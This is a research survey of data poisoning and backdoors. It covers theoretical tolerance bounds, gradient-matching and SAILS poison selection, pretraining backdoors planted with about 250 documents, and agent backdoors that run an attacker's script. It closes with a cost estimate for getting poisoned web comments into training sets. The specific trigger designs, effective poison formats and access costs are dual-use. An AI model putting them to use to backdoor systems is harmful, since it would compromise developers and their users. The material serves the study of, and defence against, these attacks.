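Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) asked in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* what any learner can achieve when the attacker has the same powers as under nasty noise and also knows which input the learner must label next. If some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to d·η. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way.

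The factor d appears because the attacker can use all its changes on whichever input is about to be tested. Suppose the class can label 101 inputs in every way. One of them makes up 80% of the data and the other 100 make up 0.2% each. In a sample of 10,000, each rare input appears about 20 times. An attacker with η = 0.1% can change ten examples, enough to relabel half the copies of any one rare input, so the learner can only guess its label. Rare inputs are tested 20% of the time, so the overall error is 10%, or about d·η. An attacker who had to choose an input in advance would cause an error of only 0.1%.

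Partition voting can match this rate up to a constant factor, as a simple calculation shows. If n examples are split by position into 4ηn parts, the attacker can spoil at most a quarter of the votes. The majority is then wrong only if another quarter of the models are wrong without the attacker's help. If the models' average error is e, this can happen on at most a fraction 4e of inputs. Each part has 1/(4η) examples, and a good learner trained on m examples has error on the order of d/m, so e is on the order of d·η. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a deterministic learner can reach this rate and also certify about ηn replacements for most inputs.

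*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a similar rule for individual tasks. If the most data-efficient learner needs n examples to predict accurately, a training set of N examples should tolerate on the order of N/n poisoned examples. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with that learner is within a constant factor of the best possible tolerance against an unlimited attacker. In the example with 101 inputs, the attacker only relabels ten examples, so limiting its computation would not help the learner. On other tasks, an attacker with limited computation might do much worse than an unlimited one.

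### What randomness changes

The results are different when no function in the class fits the data perfectly. Suppose there is only one input and its label is a fair coin toss. Without an attack, every learner is wrong half the time. If a learner answers with the majority label among a million training examples, the count of each label stays close to half a million, as in the earlier invoice example. An attacker who can change 2,000 labels (η = 0.2%) can therefore almost always reverse the majority. The attacker sees the test label and reverses the majority when it matches, so the learner is wrong nearly every time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner is similarly vulnerable on some distribution, where the attacker can make the learner's error at least twice that of the best function in the class.

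A randomised learner can avoid this by changing its answer gradually. It could answer 1 with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 as the share of 1s in the training data goes from ½ − √η to ½ + √η. For η = 0.2%, this range is about 8.9 percentage points wide. The attacker can move the share of 1s by only 0.2 points, which changes the probability of a wrong answer by about 2.2 points. But the learner sometimes gives the less likely answer when the coin is slightly biased, which adds at most about 1.1 points of error. A steeper rise would reduce this added error but give the attacker more influence over the answer.

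Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the best possible excess error, meaning error above that of the best function in the class, is on the order of √(d·η), apart from logarithmic factors. Their learner picks a function at random, and each function's probability of being picked falls exponentially with the number of training examples it gets wrong. Because of the square root, small amounts of poison do much more harm than when a perfect function exists. When d is 1, keeping the excess error to around 1% requires η to be around 0.01%, compared with 1% in the perfect case.

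The learner doesn't have to keep its random choices secret, so it doesn't need cryptography to hide them. In the coin example, it can draw a number u between 0 and 1 and answer 1 if its calculated probability is above u. An attacker who sees u can change the answer only if u falls within the 2.2-point range over which the attacker can move that probability, so the error is the same as before. For each fixed u, the learner is deterministic and some coin would defeat it, but in this model the attacker must choose the coin's bias before the learner draws u. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that any learner that works with secret randomness can be converted into one that works as well when the attacker sees the random bits before poisoning the data.

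## Experiments in which attackers optimise their poison

An attack puts an upper limit on how much poison a learner can tolerate. The limit is lower when the attacker chooses its poison well, which takes computation. Two papers have measured the effect of this computation directly by keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, letting the attacker compute for longer, and recording how much more often the attack worked.

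### One optimisation inside another

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to mislabel one particular photograph, the target. It can make small alterations, written Δ, to some of the training images. The victim then trains a model on the altered data and ends up with parameters θ(Δ). The attacker's problem is to

choose Δ to minimise the attack loss of θ(Δ), where θ(Δ) minimises the training loss on the altered data.

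The attack loss is small when the model gives the target the label the attacker wants. The attacker's optimisation problem includes the victim's training, so the attacker must train a model to evaluate even one choice of Δ exactly.

Researchers have solved this problem directly for simple classifiers, such as logistic regression. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, call the direct approach intractable for deep networks, and some arithmetic shows why. Altering 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs means choosing 3,072 colour values in each of 500 images, or about 1.5 million numbers. An attacker who tested each number separately would need 1.5 million training runs to find the direction of its first small step. Calculus can give the direction for every number at once, but only by working backwards through the whole of training, which is about 15,600 steps in their experiments.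 The attacker would have to repeat this every time it adjusted the poison.

### Cheaper approximations

In *MetaPoison*, Huang and Geiping (2020) worked backwards through only a few training steps. In this method, called unrolling, the attacker takes a partly trained model, trains it a little further on data that includes the poison, measures how its prediction for the target has changed, and adjusts the poison to increase that change. A real victim's model passes through many stages of training, so the attacker averages over models stopped at different stages. Correctly labelled poison made this way could fool deep networks trained from scratch, which earlier attacks of this kind had not done.

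The attack still took a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that each adjustment takes as much work as six passes through the training data for each model. With 60 adjustments, 24 models and some preliminary training, the total is 8,893 passes. A victim in their experiments makes 40 passes, so the attacker does as much work as about 220 victims.

Their own method, gradient matching, avoids simulating the training at all. Each training step moves the model's parameters in a direction given by the gradient, which depends on the examples in use. If the attacker could put the target into the training data with the wrong label, ordinary training would teach the model the mistake. The rules of this attack forbid that, so the attacker alters other images until their combined gradient points the same way as the mislabelled target's would. It minimises

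1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (|g_target| |g_poison|),

which is 0 when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The attacker calculates both gradients on a single trained clean model, whose parameters stay fixed, and processes only the images it will poison. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training, and the training steps are small enough, the attack loss falls at every step. The proof does not guarantee success, because the attacker aligns the gradients only at the clean model's parameters. But when the researchers measured the alignment during a real training run, it stayed positive throughout.

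Poisoning ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs, would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor (GPU) by unrolling. Gradient matching takes less than four hours, and the clean model it needs is free to download. With 0.05% of the images poisoned this way, newly trained networks gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against an 18-layer network, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison.

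The provable attacks of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody work on any deterministic learner that sometimes fails even without poisoning, but they would need at least a trillion training runs for a million examples. Gradient matching takes very little computation by comparison, though it has no such guarantee.

### Attacking a model the attacker does not have

The attacker usually doesn't have the victim's exact model, so it prepares the poison on a surrogate, a model it trains or downloads to predict how the poison will affect the victim's. Whether the poison transfers depends on how similar the two models are. In one benchmark, Geiping and colleagues prepared poison on a ResNet-18 network. It worked 45% of the time on new networks of the same design, 36% on a fairly similar design (MobileNet-V2) and 8% on a less similar one (VGG11). When they prepared the same amount of poison on six surrogates,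 two of each design, the rates were 49%, 38% and 35%, so the extra computation made up for not knowing the victim's design.

The attacker can also account for details of the victim's training. Many victims randomly crop and flip their images, which cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied random crops and flips while preparing the poison, the rate rose to 91%. The attacker also didn't need the victim's exact dataset. The attack worked in four runs out of five when the surrogate model was trained on a random half of ImageNet and the victim on a different random half.

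Geiping and colleagues found a commercial service harder to poison. They uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design. They had to allow larger changes to the images, and the model gave the target the attacker's label in only one of five runs, though that label was among its top five predictions in every run.

### Choosing which examples to poison

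When the target is a language model, attackers more naturally choose among whole examples, because text cannot be adjusted slightly the way an image's pixels can. Developers also often fine-tune an existing model on a few hundred examples, which takes minutes, so an attacker can actually run the victim's training many times. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, knowledge that makes such trials possible.

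*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor and has already fixed the trigger, the planted behaviour and the number of poisoned examples. The attacker chooses only which ordinary requests to turn into poison. There are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine requests from 900 candidates.

Their main victim model is LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model with eight billion parameters. One backdoor makes it refuse harmless requests, another makes it reply with a destructive computer command, and a third makes it agree to harmful requests. In the small version of the benchmark, these backdoors use four, five and two poisoned examples, mixed with 200, 100 and 100 clean ones respectively, so the contamination rate is between 2% and 5%.

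To score a set, the attacker fine-tunes the model on the clean data plus that set, then gives it 100 or 150 requests containing the trigger and measures the probability the model assigns to the planted response. One trial takes about three minutes on a single GPU. The attacker doesn't score sets by how often the backdoor works because 82% of random sets for the refusal backdoor never work at all, and that score couldn't show which of them came closer to working. Muhamed and colleagues calculate the final success rates on separate requests that were not used to choose the set.

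At three minutes each, the attacker can try only a tiny fraction of the sets. Their method, SAILS, therefore trains a second model to predict the results:

1. The attacker runs trials on 500 random sets.
2. It trains a scorer, a small language model with 66 million parameters, to predict each set's result from its text.
3. The scorer rates 500,000 new sets, which takes about five minutes.
4. The attacker runs real trials on ten of these, mostly the scorer's favourites plus a few random ones, adds the results to the scorer's training data, and goes back to step 2.

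At the end, the attacker uses the best set it has actually tried, so a set that the scorer overrates wastes only one trial.

The scorer rates whole sets because examples affect one another. Muhamed and colleagues also built up a refusal set by trying every possible addition at each stage. The best pair they found never worked, but the best three worked 33% of the time and the best four 76%. Four copies of the best single example never worked, and the four examples that did best individually worked only 49% of the time together.

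The table gives success rates on the small benchmark. For a given backdoor, every row uses the same number of poisoned examples. The TRAK rows use an existing method that estimates each example's effect separately, mainly from gradients, and adds up the estimates.

| How the attacker chooses | Trials | Refuse harmless requests | Destructive command | Agree to harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
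| At random (average) | 0 | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| TRAK, best of the top 10 sets | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| TRAK, best of the top 1,500 sets | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% |
| SAILS | 3,000 | 78% | 91% | 74% |

The 1,500 trials take 75 GPU-hours, and training the scorer and checking its final choices takes about one more. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that these 76 GPU-hours cost $75 to $150. This covers one backdoor, made by somebody who already has the method. Their reported experiments took 5,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours altogether, and the exploratory work took about as much again.

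Some of the paper's summary figures need qualification. According to its conclusion, SAILS works with about 500 trials, but that is roughly where further trials start to help less, and the success rates in the table took 1,500 or 3,000. The abstract reports an average lead of 30 percentage points over the strongest methods that score examples separately, but those methods had only ten trials. When SAILS and TRAK each had 1,500 trials, SAILS led by 21 points. The table also shows only the best version of SAILS for each backdoor. In a separate comparison, the plain version described above had success rates of 67%, 88% and 62%.

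### What extra computation buys

Suppose a model tolerates a set of poisoned examples if the refusal backdoor works less than half the time. The model then tolerates four examples picked at random, even if the attacker tries 1,500 random sets and keeps the best. It doesn't tolerate four examples picked with SAILS, which takes about as much computation as that random search, roughly 75 GPU-hours. So the tolerance depends on how the attacker uses its computation, not only on the amount.

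Muhamed and colleagues looked at this more closely with SmolLM-360M, a language model small enough for a trial to take one minute. They fixed the poison at two examples among 22 and varied the number of trials from ten to several thousand. TRAK reached 36% with ten trials and 54% with 1,500. The rate from trying random sets levelled off at about 45%. SAILS reached 68% after about 370 trials, or six GPU-hours. (An appendix gives 1,068 trials for what seems to be the same result, which would be 18 GPU-hours.) The highest rate, 74%, came from training a language model to write poison sets and rewarding it according to real trials. This took about 6,500 trials, or 108 GPU-hours, several times as many as SAILS for a gain of six points.

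More computation can make an attack worse if the attacker uses it to optimise against a poor surrogate. When Muhamed and colleagues used TRAK to select from 50,000 candidates instead of 900, the selected sets had higher predicted scores, but the success rate fell from 36% to 16%. The larger search mostly found examples whose effect TRAK overestimates. SAILS, which keeps checking its scorer against real trials, improved from 60% to 68% with the larger pool.

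*Witches' Brew* reports the other measurement at a fixed poison count. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded 40% of the time after 50 rounds of adjustment and 91% after 250. The experiment covered only ten targets, so these rates could easily be off by ten points or so, but the difference between them is much larger.

In both papers, a given amount of poison does much more harm when the attacker uses computation to optimise it. But most of the difference arises between using no computation and using a few GPU-hours or days, which almost any attacker can obtain. Neither paper reports how many more poisoned examples an attacker who doesn't optimise them would need to do the same harm. That number would directly show how much more poison a learner can tolerate when the attacker's computation is limited.

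### When the victim is too expensive to train

SAILS relies on trials that take little computation, and the computation it needs grows with the victim's. In the full version of the benchmark, the victim trains for longer on 900 or more clean examples, plus nine, nine and five poisoned ones for the three backdoors. Each trial takes 40 minutes, so 1,500 of them would need 1,000 GPU-hours. Muhamed and colleagues instead trained the scorer on small trials and ran only ten full ones, using about 82 GPU-hours in total. The backdoors worked 80%, 69% and 58% of the time. The best of 120 full trials on random sets, which would take the same amount of computation, reached 58%, 49% and 48%.

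Attackers can also target a very large model by using someone else's hardware. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, through a commercial service without access to the model's weights. They planted the refusal backdoor with two poisoned examples in a training set of 202. After 200 trials of about ten minutes each, SAILS reached 72%, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random sets and 16% for the average random set.

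Nobody can repeat the pretraining of a large model hundreds of times to choose poison, so an attacker would have to choose it on other models and hope that it transfers. The evidence that it does is weak. Muhamed and colleagues took ten poison sets that SAILS had chosen for LLaMA-3-8B and ten random ones, and tried them on nine other models with each of the three backdoors. The best SAILS set beat the best random set in 16 of the 27 comparisons, often by a small margin, and chance would give 13 or 14. A limit on computation might therefore protect a pretrained model from this kind of optimisation, but not from poison that works without it. In one pretraining experiment, 250 unoptimised documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

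### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows only that a particular method did not work with the computation the attacker was willing to use, and a better method may work soon afterwards.

In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested a range of outlier filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Some judged an example by its distance from its nearest neighbours, for instance, and others by how badly the model fitted it. Many existing attacks failed against the filters, so an owner who had tried only those attacks would have thought the filters worked. Koh and his colleagues then designed three attacks to evade the filters. By adding 3% poison, they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

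*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that the filters rely on poison lying far from the clean data. An attacker can place its poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbours, or make evading the filter part of its optimisation.

Gradient matching gets past filters that delete unusual images, though it isn't designed to, because it changes the images so little. In one test, Geiping and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class. A filter that deleted the 500 most unusual images in the class caught 248 poisoned ones, whereas deleting 500 at random would have caught about 200.

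The only defence that partly worked in their experiments was adding random noise to every training step, which limits how much any one example can influence the model. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knew how much noise to expect could also include it when preparing the poison, which restored some of the attack's success.

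An attack that looks sophisticated can still be a poor test of a model's safety. On the backdoor that makes a model agree to harmful requests, plain TRAK had a success rate of 0% after ten trials, while sets chosen at random averaged 28% and SAILS reached 67% by choosing a different pair of examples. An owner who tested the model only against TRAK would have seen no sign that the backdoor could work.

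Muhamed and colleagues report that doubling the clean data, while leaving the poison as it was, stopped all three backdoors from working in a simplified kind of training that uses the whole dataset at every step. With ordinary training, which uses a small random batch at each step, some runs on the same data still produced a backdoor that worked up to 71% of the time. The attacker was using sets it had chosen for the original amount of clean data, and they did not repeat the search for the larger dataset. They also did not test SAILS against filters or other active defences.

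## Experiments with fixed poison in language-model training

An attacker who lacks the compute to optimise poison for a large model can still write some in advance and try to get it into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has only about a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many pre-written poison documents it takes to plant a backdoor. Their poison needs no surrogate model or trial runs, and a laptop could produce it in seconds. The number of documents that suffices is therefore an upper limit on the model's tolerance against practically any attacker.

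### 250 documents at every size

Each poisoned document contains up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a made-up trigger word and 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. A model that learns from these documents writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model agree to harmful requests can be detected only after the model has learned to refuse them.

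The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

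To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became visibly incoherent.

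With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same number of documents was therefore enough for the largest model, even though their share of the training set was more than twenty times smaller.

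With only three poison counts tested, though, the final results would have been the same if the threshold had risen from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. The course of training gives better evidence on whether the threshold depends on model size. Because the poison is spread evenly, a model trained with 500 poisoned documents has processed about 250 of them by the halfway point. The backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, most consistently in the runs with 500.

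The effects of model size and the amount of clean data are also hard to separate. The larger models had more clean data to dilute the poison, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, so the two effects may roughly cancel. The extra runs with half and double the data separate them, but only over a fourfold range of data and only for the two smaller models.

### Count against share

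Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers have published its intermediate versions. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They varied the poisoned share directly, from 0.1% to 5%, by changing both how many batches contained poison and how much each of those batches contained. The backdoor's success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

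Each poisoned example had less effect when the poison was packed densely into batches. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch, so Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data to learn the attack. If an attacker's documents land at random positions in a huge corpus, they are spread across batches without the attacker having to arrange it.

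The amount of clean training beforehand made little difference either. At the same learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment), four batches made up entirely of poison were enough whether Pythia had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch languages in more than 80% of triggered cases after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results in which the required number of poisoned examples grows like log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. By that formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the required number by only about 17%. They caution that other formulas can fit the same data, so this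 one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

The victim's learning rate had a much larger effect. On 1,000 examples, lowering the service's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they planted a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. One model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. It also refused 93% of requests with a similar trigger, so it had learned to recognize the trigger fairly precisely. Again, increasing the clean data a hundredfold had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

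### Harder behaviours

The figure of 250 applies to one very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more poison. *SilentCall* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. Its backdoor makes an agent (a model that can operate software tools) issue a hidden tool call. The paper reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and counts a backdoor as installed if it works at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when the poison made up almost half of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often met it.

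Grouping the same runs by the share of poison showed no steady trend. This supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. The clean data kept the backdoor conditional on the trigger. If an attacker adds more poisoned examples than there are clean ones, the model may misbehave without the trigger, which the owner can easily notice.

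In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour during pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor makes the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can replace the script at any time without changing the model again.

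One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything after training.

Hu and colleagues had another language model write the poison, about 500,000 short documents that made up 0.1% of the tokens. In the largest model, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of test prompts with the file-path trigger and on 10.5% with the rare string. They count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. With the path trigger, the two smaller models reached 51.9% and 13.1%. All three models trained on the same amounts of clean data and poison, so model size alone made the attack stronger in these models.

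The format of the poison mattered even more. The results above come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note mentioning that a certain path now starts a certain installation command. When the documents showed sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the same share of poison reached 3.2% with the path trigger and 0% with the rare string. An attacker needs insight to choose a better format, but hardly any computation.

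Hu and colleagues also tried less poison in the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare string. The backdoor worked on 0.8% of prompts with about 50,000 poisoned documents and on 1.4% with 2,500. Each figure comes from a single training run, and 1.4% is only about 14 of roughly 1,000 prompts. Results also vary widely between runs. At the full 0.1% of poison, three runs averaged 10.5%, but one of them reached 20.0%. The two figures therefore don't show that 2,500 documents work better than 50,000. However, the model never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger, which shows that even a small amount of poison can leave a weak backdoor.

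Whether a model tolerates 2,500 documents therefore depends on what the owner considers a failure. If failure means that the backdoor works on half of prompts, the model tolerates 500,000 documents with this trigger. But a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of machines.

The largest runs are in *Gaperon* (2025), which trained French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The training data included 25,600 examples for a trigger that switches the output to French and as many for one that switches it to German. Each example appeared once. The runs show that a backdoor can work even when its examples are diluted in trillions of tokens. They don't test whether the 250 documents that sufficed for gibberish would be enough at that scale, because each trigger had about a hundred times as many examples.

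| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Clean data | Poisoned examples | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 6–260 billion tokens | 250 | Works at every size; 100 fail |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | About 1,000–100,000 examples | 50–90 | Works over 80% of the time |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | 795–3,181 examples | About 1,000 | Often works at least 90% of the time; never below 750 |
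| *Gaperon*, pretraining | Switch to French or German | 2–4 trillion tokens | 25,600 per trigger | Works 90–99% of the time |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, rare string | Runs the attacker's script | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, rare string | Runs the attacker's script | 100 billion tokens | About 500,000 | 10.5% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, file path | Runs the attacker's script | 100 billion tokens | About 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts |

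### What later training removes

Companies train a language model further before they release it, which can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the language switch slowly became less reliable. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, although every version had worked almost perfectly at first. In the fine-tuning experiments with Llama, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

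They also simulated safety training by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, with German answers representing harmful behaviour. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples nearly eliminated the backdoor. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but not to zero.

The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents persisted through three stages of training on clean data after pretraining. It seldom worked right after pretraining, because the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, made it work more often. In the largest model, the path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after this stage, 91.3% after training on preferred answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

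Two differences probably explain much of the contrast. The simulated safety training directly discouraged the planted behaviour, while the agents' clean data taught them to use commands and did not contradict the planted rule. Hu and colleagues also used far more poison than the few hundred documents in the gibberish experiments. Nobody has varied these factors separately. The results also depend on the behaviour. In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues, who devised the gibberish attack, found that it survived fine-tuning, while a backdoor for harmful requests mostly did not.

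Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. They did not put the models they poisoned with 250 documents through realistic safety training, and their experiment with agents started from a much larger dose. So the low count applies to planting a simple backdoor during pretraining, and one that lasts until release could need many more documents.

### Poison that makes the whole model worse

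For an attacker who wants to lower a model's overall quality, the share matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this by comparing a poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training length. They measured the damage on clean text as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, built like the open OLMo models, on web text mixed with poisoned conversations. In each conversation, the user's message contained a trigger, and the assistant replied either with random characters or with a French translation of an English document. The shares of poison were larger than in the backdoor experiments. For both kinds of poison, the damage approximately followed a power law,

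Δ ≈ C · η^a,

where η is the share of poisoned tokens and the exponent a is generally not a whole number.

A smooth theory of learning would predict an exponent of a = 2. Under such a theory, a small share η of poison moves the trained parameters by a distance proportional to η, and the clean loss rises with the square of that distance because it is lowest at the clean solution. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues prove that a fractional exponent requires something less smooth, and they propose a mechanism based on rare but informative examples.

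The solvable model is a linear regression with P unknown weights and D training examples, each of which carries information about one weight. The chance that a clean example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so some clean examples are very large. The learner clips every example at a level τ. A higher τ preserves more of the information in the large clean examples but lets each poisoned example do more harm, and the best τ balances the two effects.

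If P and D grow in proportion, each weight has only a handful of examples, and one poisoned example can ruin it. The excess error is then about

K · τ^(−q) + C′ · η · τ²,

where K and C′ are constants. The first term is the information lost to clipping, and the second is the damage to the small share of weights that the poison hits. The two are equal when τ is proportional to η^(−1/(q+2)), which gives an error proportional to η^(q/(q+2)).

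If there are many examples for every weight, clean data dilute the poison everywhere. The excess error becomes the square of a sum,

(A · τ^(−(q−1)) + B · η · τ)²,

with other constants A and B. The best clipping level is now proportional to η^(−1/q), and the error to η^(2−2/q).

For q = 2 the exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the poison by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. Simulations of the regression model match both exponents.

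The step from regression to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues suggest that the length of training acts as the clipping level, because a model trained for longer learns more of the weak patterns in both the clean data and the poison. This fits how the measured exponent a changed during training. It started near 1, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. But to derive the power law, they must assume that the training runs happened to be about the right length, and they say that very small shares of poison need further experiments.

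Their law implies that a learner can tolerate a certain share of poison rather than a certain count. If C and a stay fixed, an attacker facing ten times as much clean data needs ten times as much poison to do the same damage. The tolerable share varies with model size and training length, because C and a do. The law describes only perplexity on clean text, so it can't be used to predict how often a trigger works, although the poisoned conversations contained one.

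### Why a tiny share is enough for a backdoor

For a target error of 5%, Kearns and Li's theorem puts the critical contamination rate at 4.76%. In the training set of the 13-billion-parameter model, that share would be about 12.4 billion tokens, roughly 30,000 times as many as the 250 documents contain. The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns classifiers with two labels. The two results are compatible because the theorem limits average error on ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger.

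Suppose a model gets 4% of ordinary prompts wrong, one prompt in ten million contains the trigger by chance, and the backdoor works every time. The average error rises from 4% to about 4.00001%. The model still meets a 5% error target, yet the attacker can make it fail at any time by adding the trigger to a prompt.

In two experiments, poisoning barely changed scores on general benchmarks. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia with the original on eight benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point.

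Under the power law for overall damage, with C = 1 and a = ½ (both values invented for illustration), a poisoned share of 0.00016% raises perplexity by 0.13%, for example from 10 to 10.013. This damage would be very hard to notice, but the figure is only a rough indication because the share is far below those Halder and colleagues tested.

The proof of the malicious-noise bound also suggests why the backdoor experiments find that an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the data. In the proof, the attacker needs a large share only because it has to match the honest copies of a common input. A made-up trigger has practically no honest copies to match, so even one poisoned document might be enough for an ideal learner to learn what follows the trigger. Actual training presumably needs about 250 because it is slow to pick up a rule that rarely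 appears in the data. Extra clean data doesn't make the attack harder if none of it shows the trigger followed by normal text. The experiments fit this explanation but don't test it, which would require adding honest documents that contain the trigger.

In principle, a learner could use extra clean data to tolerate more poison, as the Lethal Dose Conjecture suggests for the best learners. But partition voting would need at least 501 models to withstand 250 inserted documents. If the 260 billion tokens of the largest run were split among them, each model would get only about 520 million, less than a tenth of what the smallest run used.

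## Measurements of cost and access for small and large attackers

An attacker can write 250 poisoned documents on a laptop in seconds. For an outsider, most of the work is getting them into a training set, which requires access to web pages rather than computation.

### From a web comment to a training set

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that a comment on a web page will reach a language model's training data. The researchers simulated the attack to avoid harming real sites. They took pages collected in late 2025 by Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and replaced the comments with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the tools that prepared Dolma 3, an open training set.

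A comment has to get past three obstacles:

- The page must have a comment section. Of about 182,000 sampled pages, 3.4% did.
- The software that turns a web page into plain text must keep the comment. It did so 71.9% of the time.
- The page must pass the filters. Rules about matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of pages, a test for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality score let through 47.1% of what remained. That leaves 5.5%.

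The chance of inclusion is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

If 0.13% of pages pass (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%), an attacker must try about 192,000 pages on average to place 250 documents. If pages pass or fail independently, an attacker who wants to be 95% sure of reaching 250 needs about 213,000.

Most of these attempts cost almost nothing because the page has no place to post a comment, so the attacker writes only about 6,500 comments. If each comment cost ten cents in accounts and automation (an invented figure), the attack would cost about $650.

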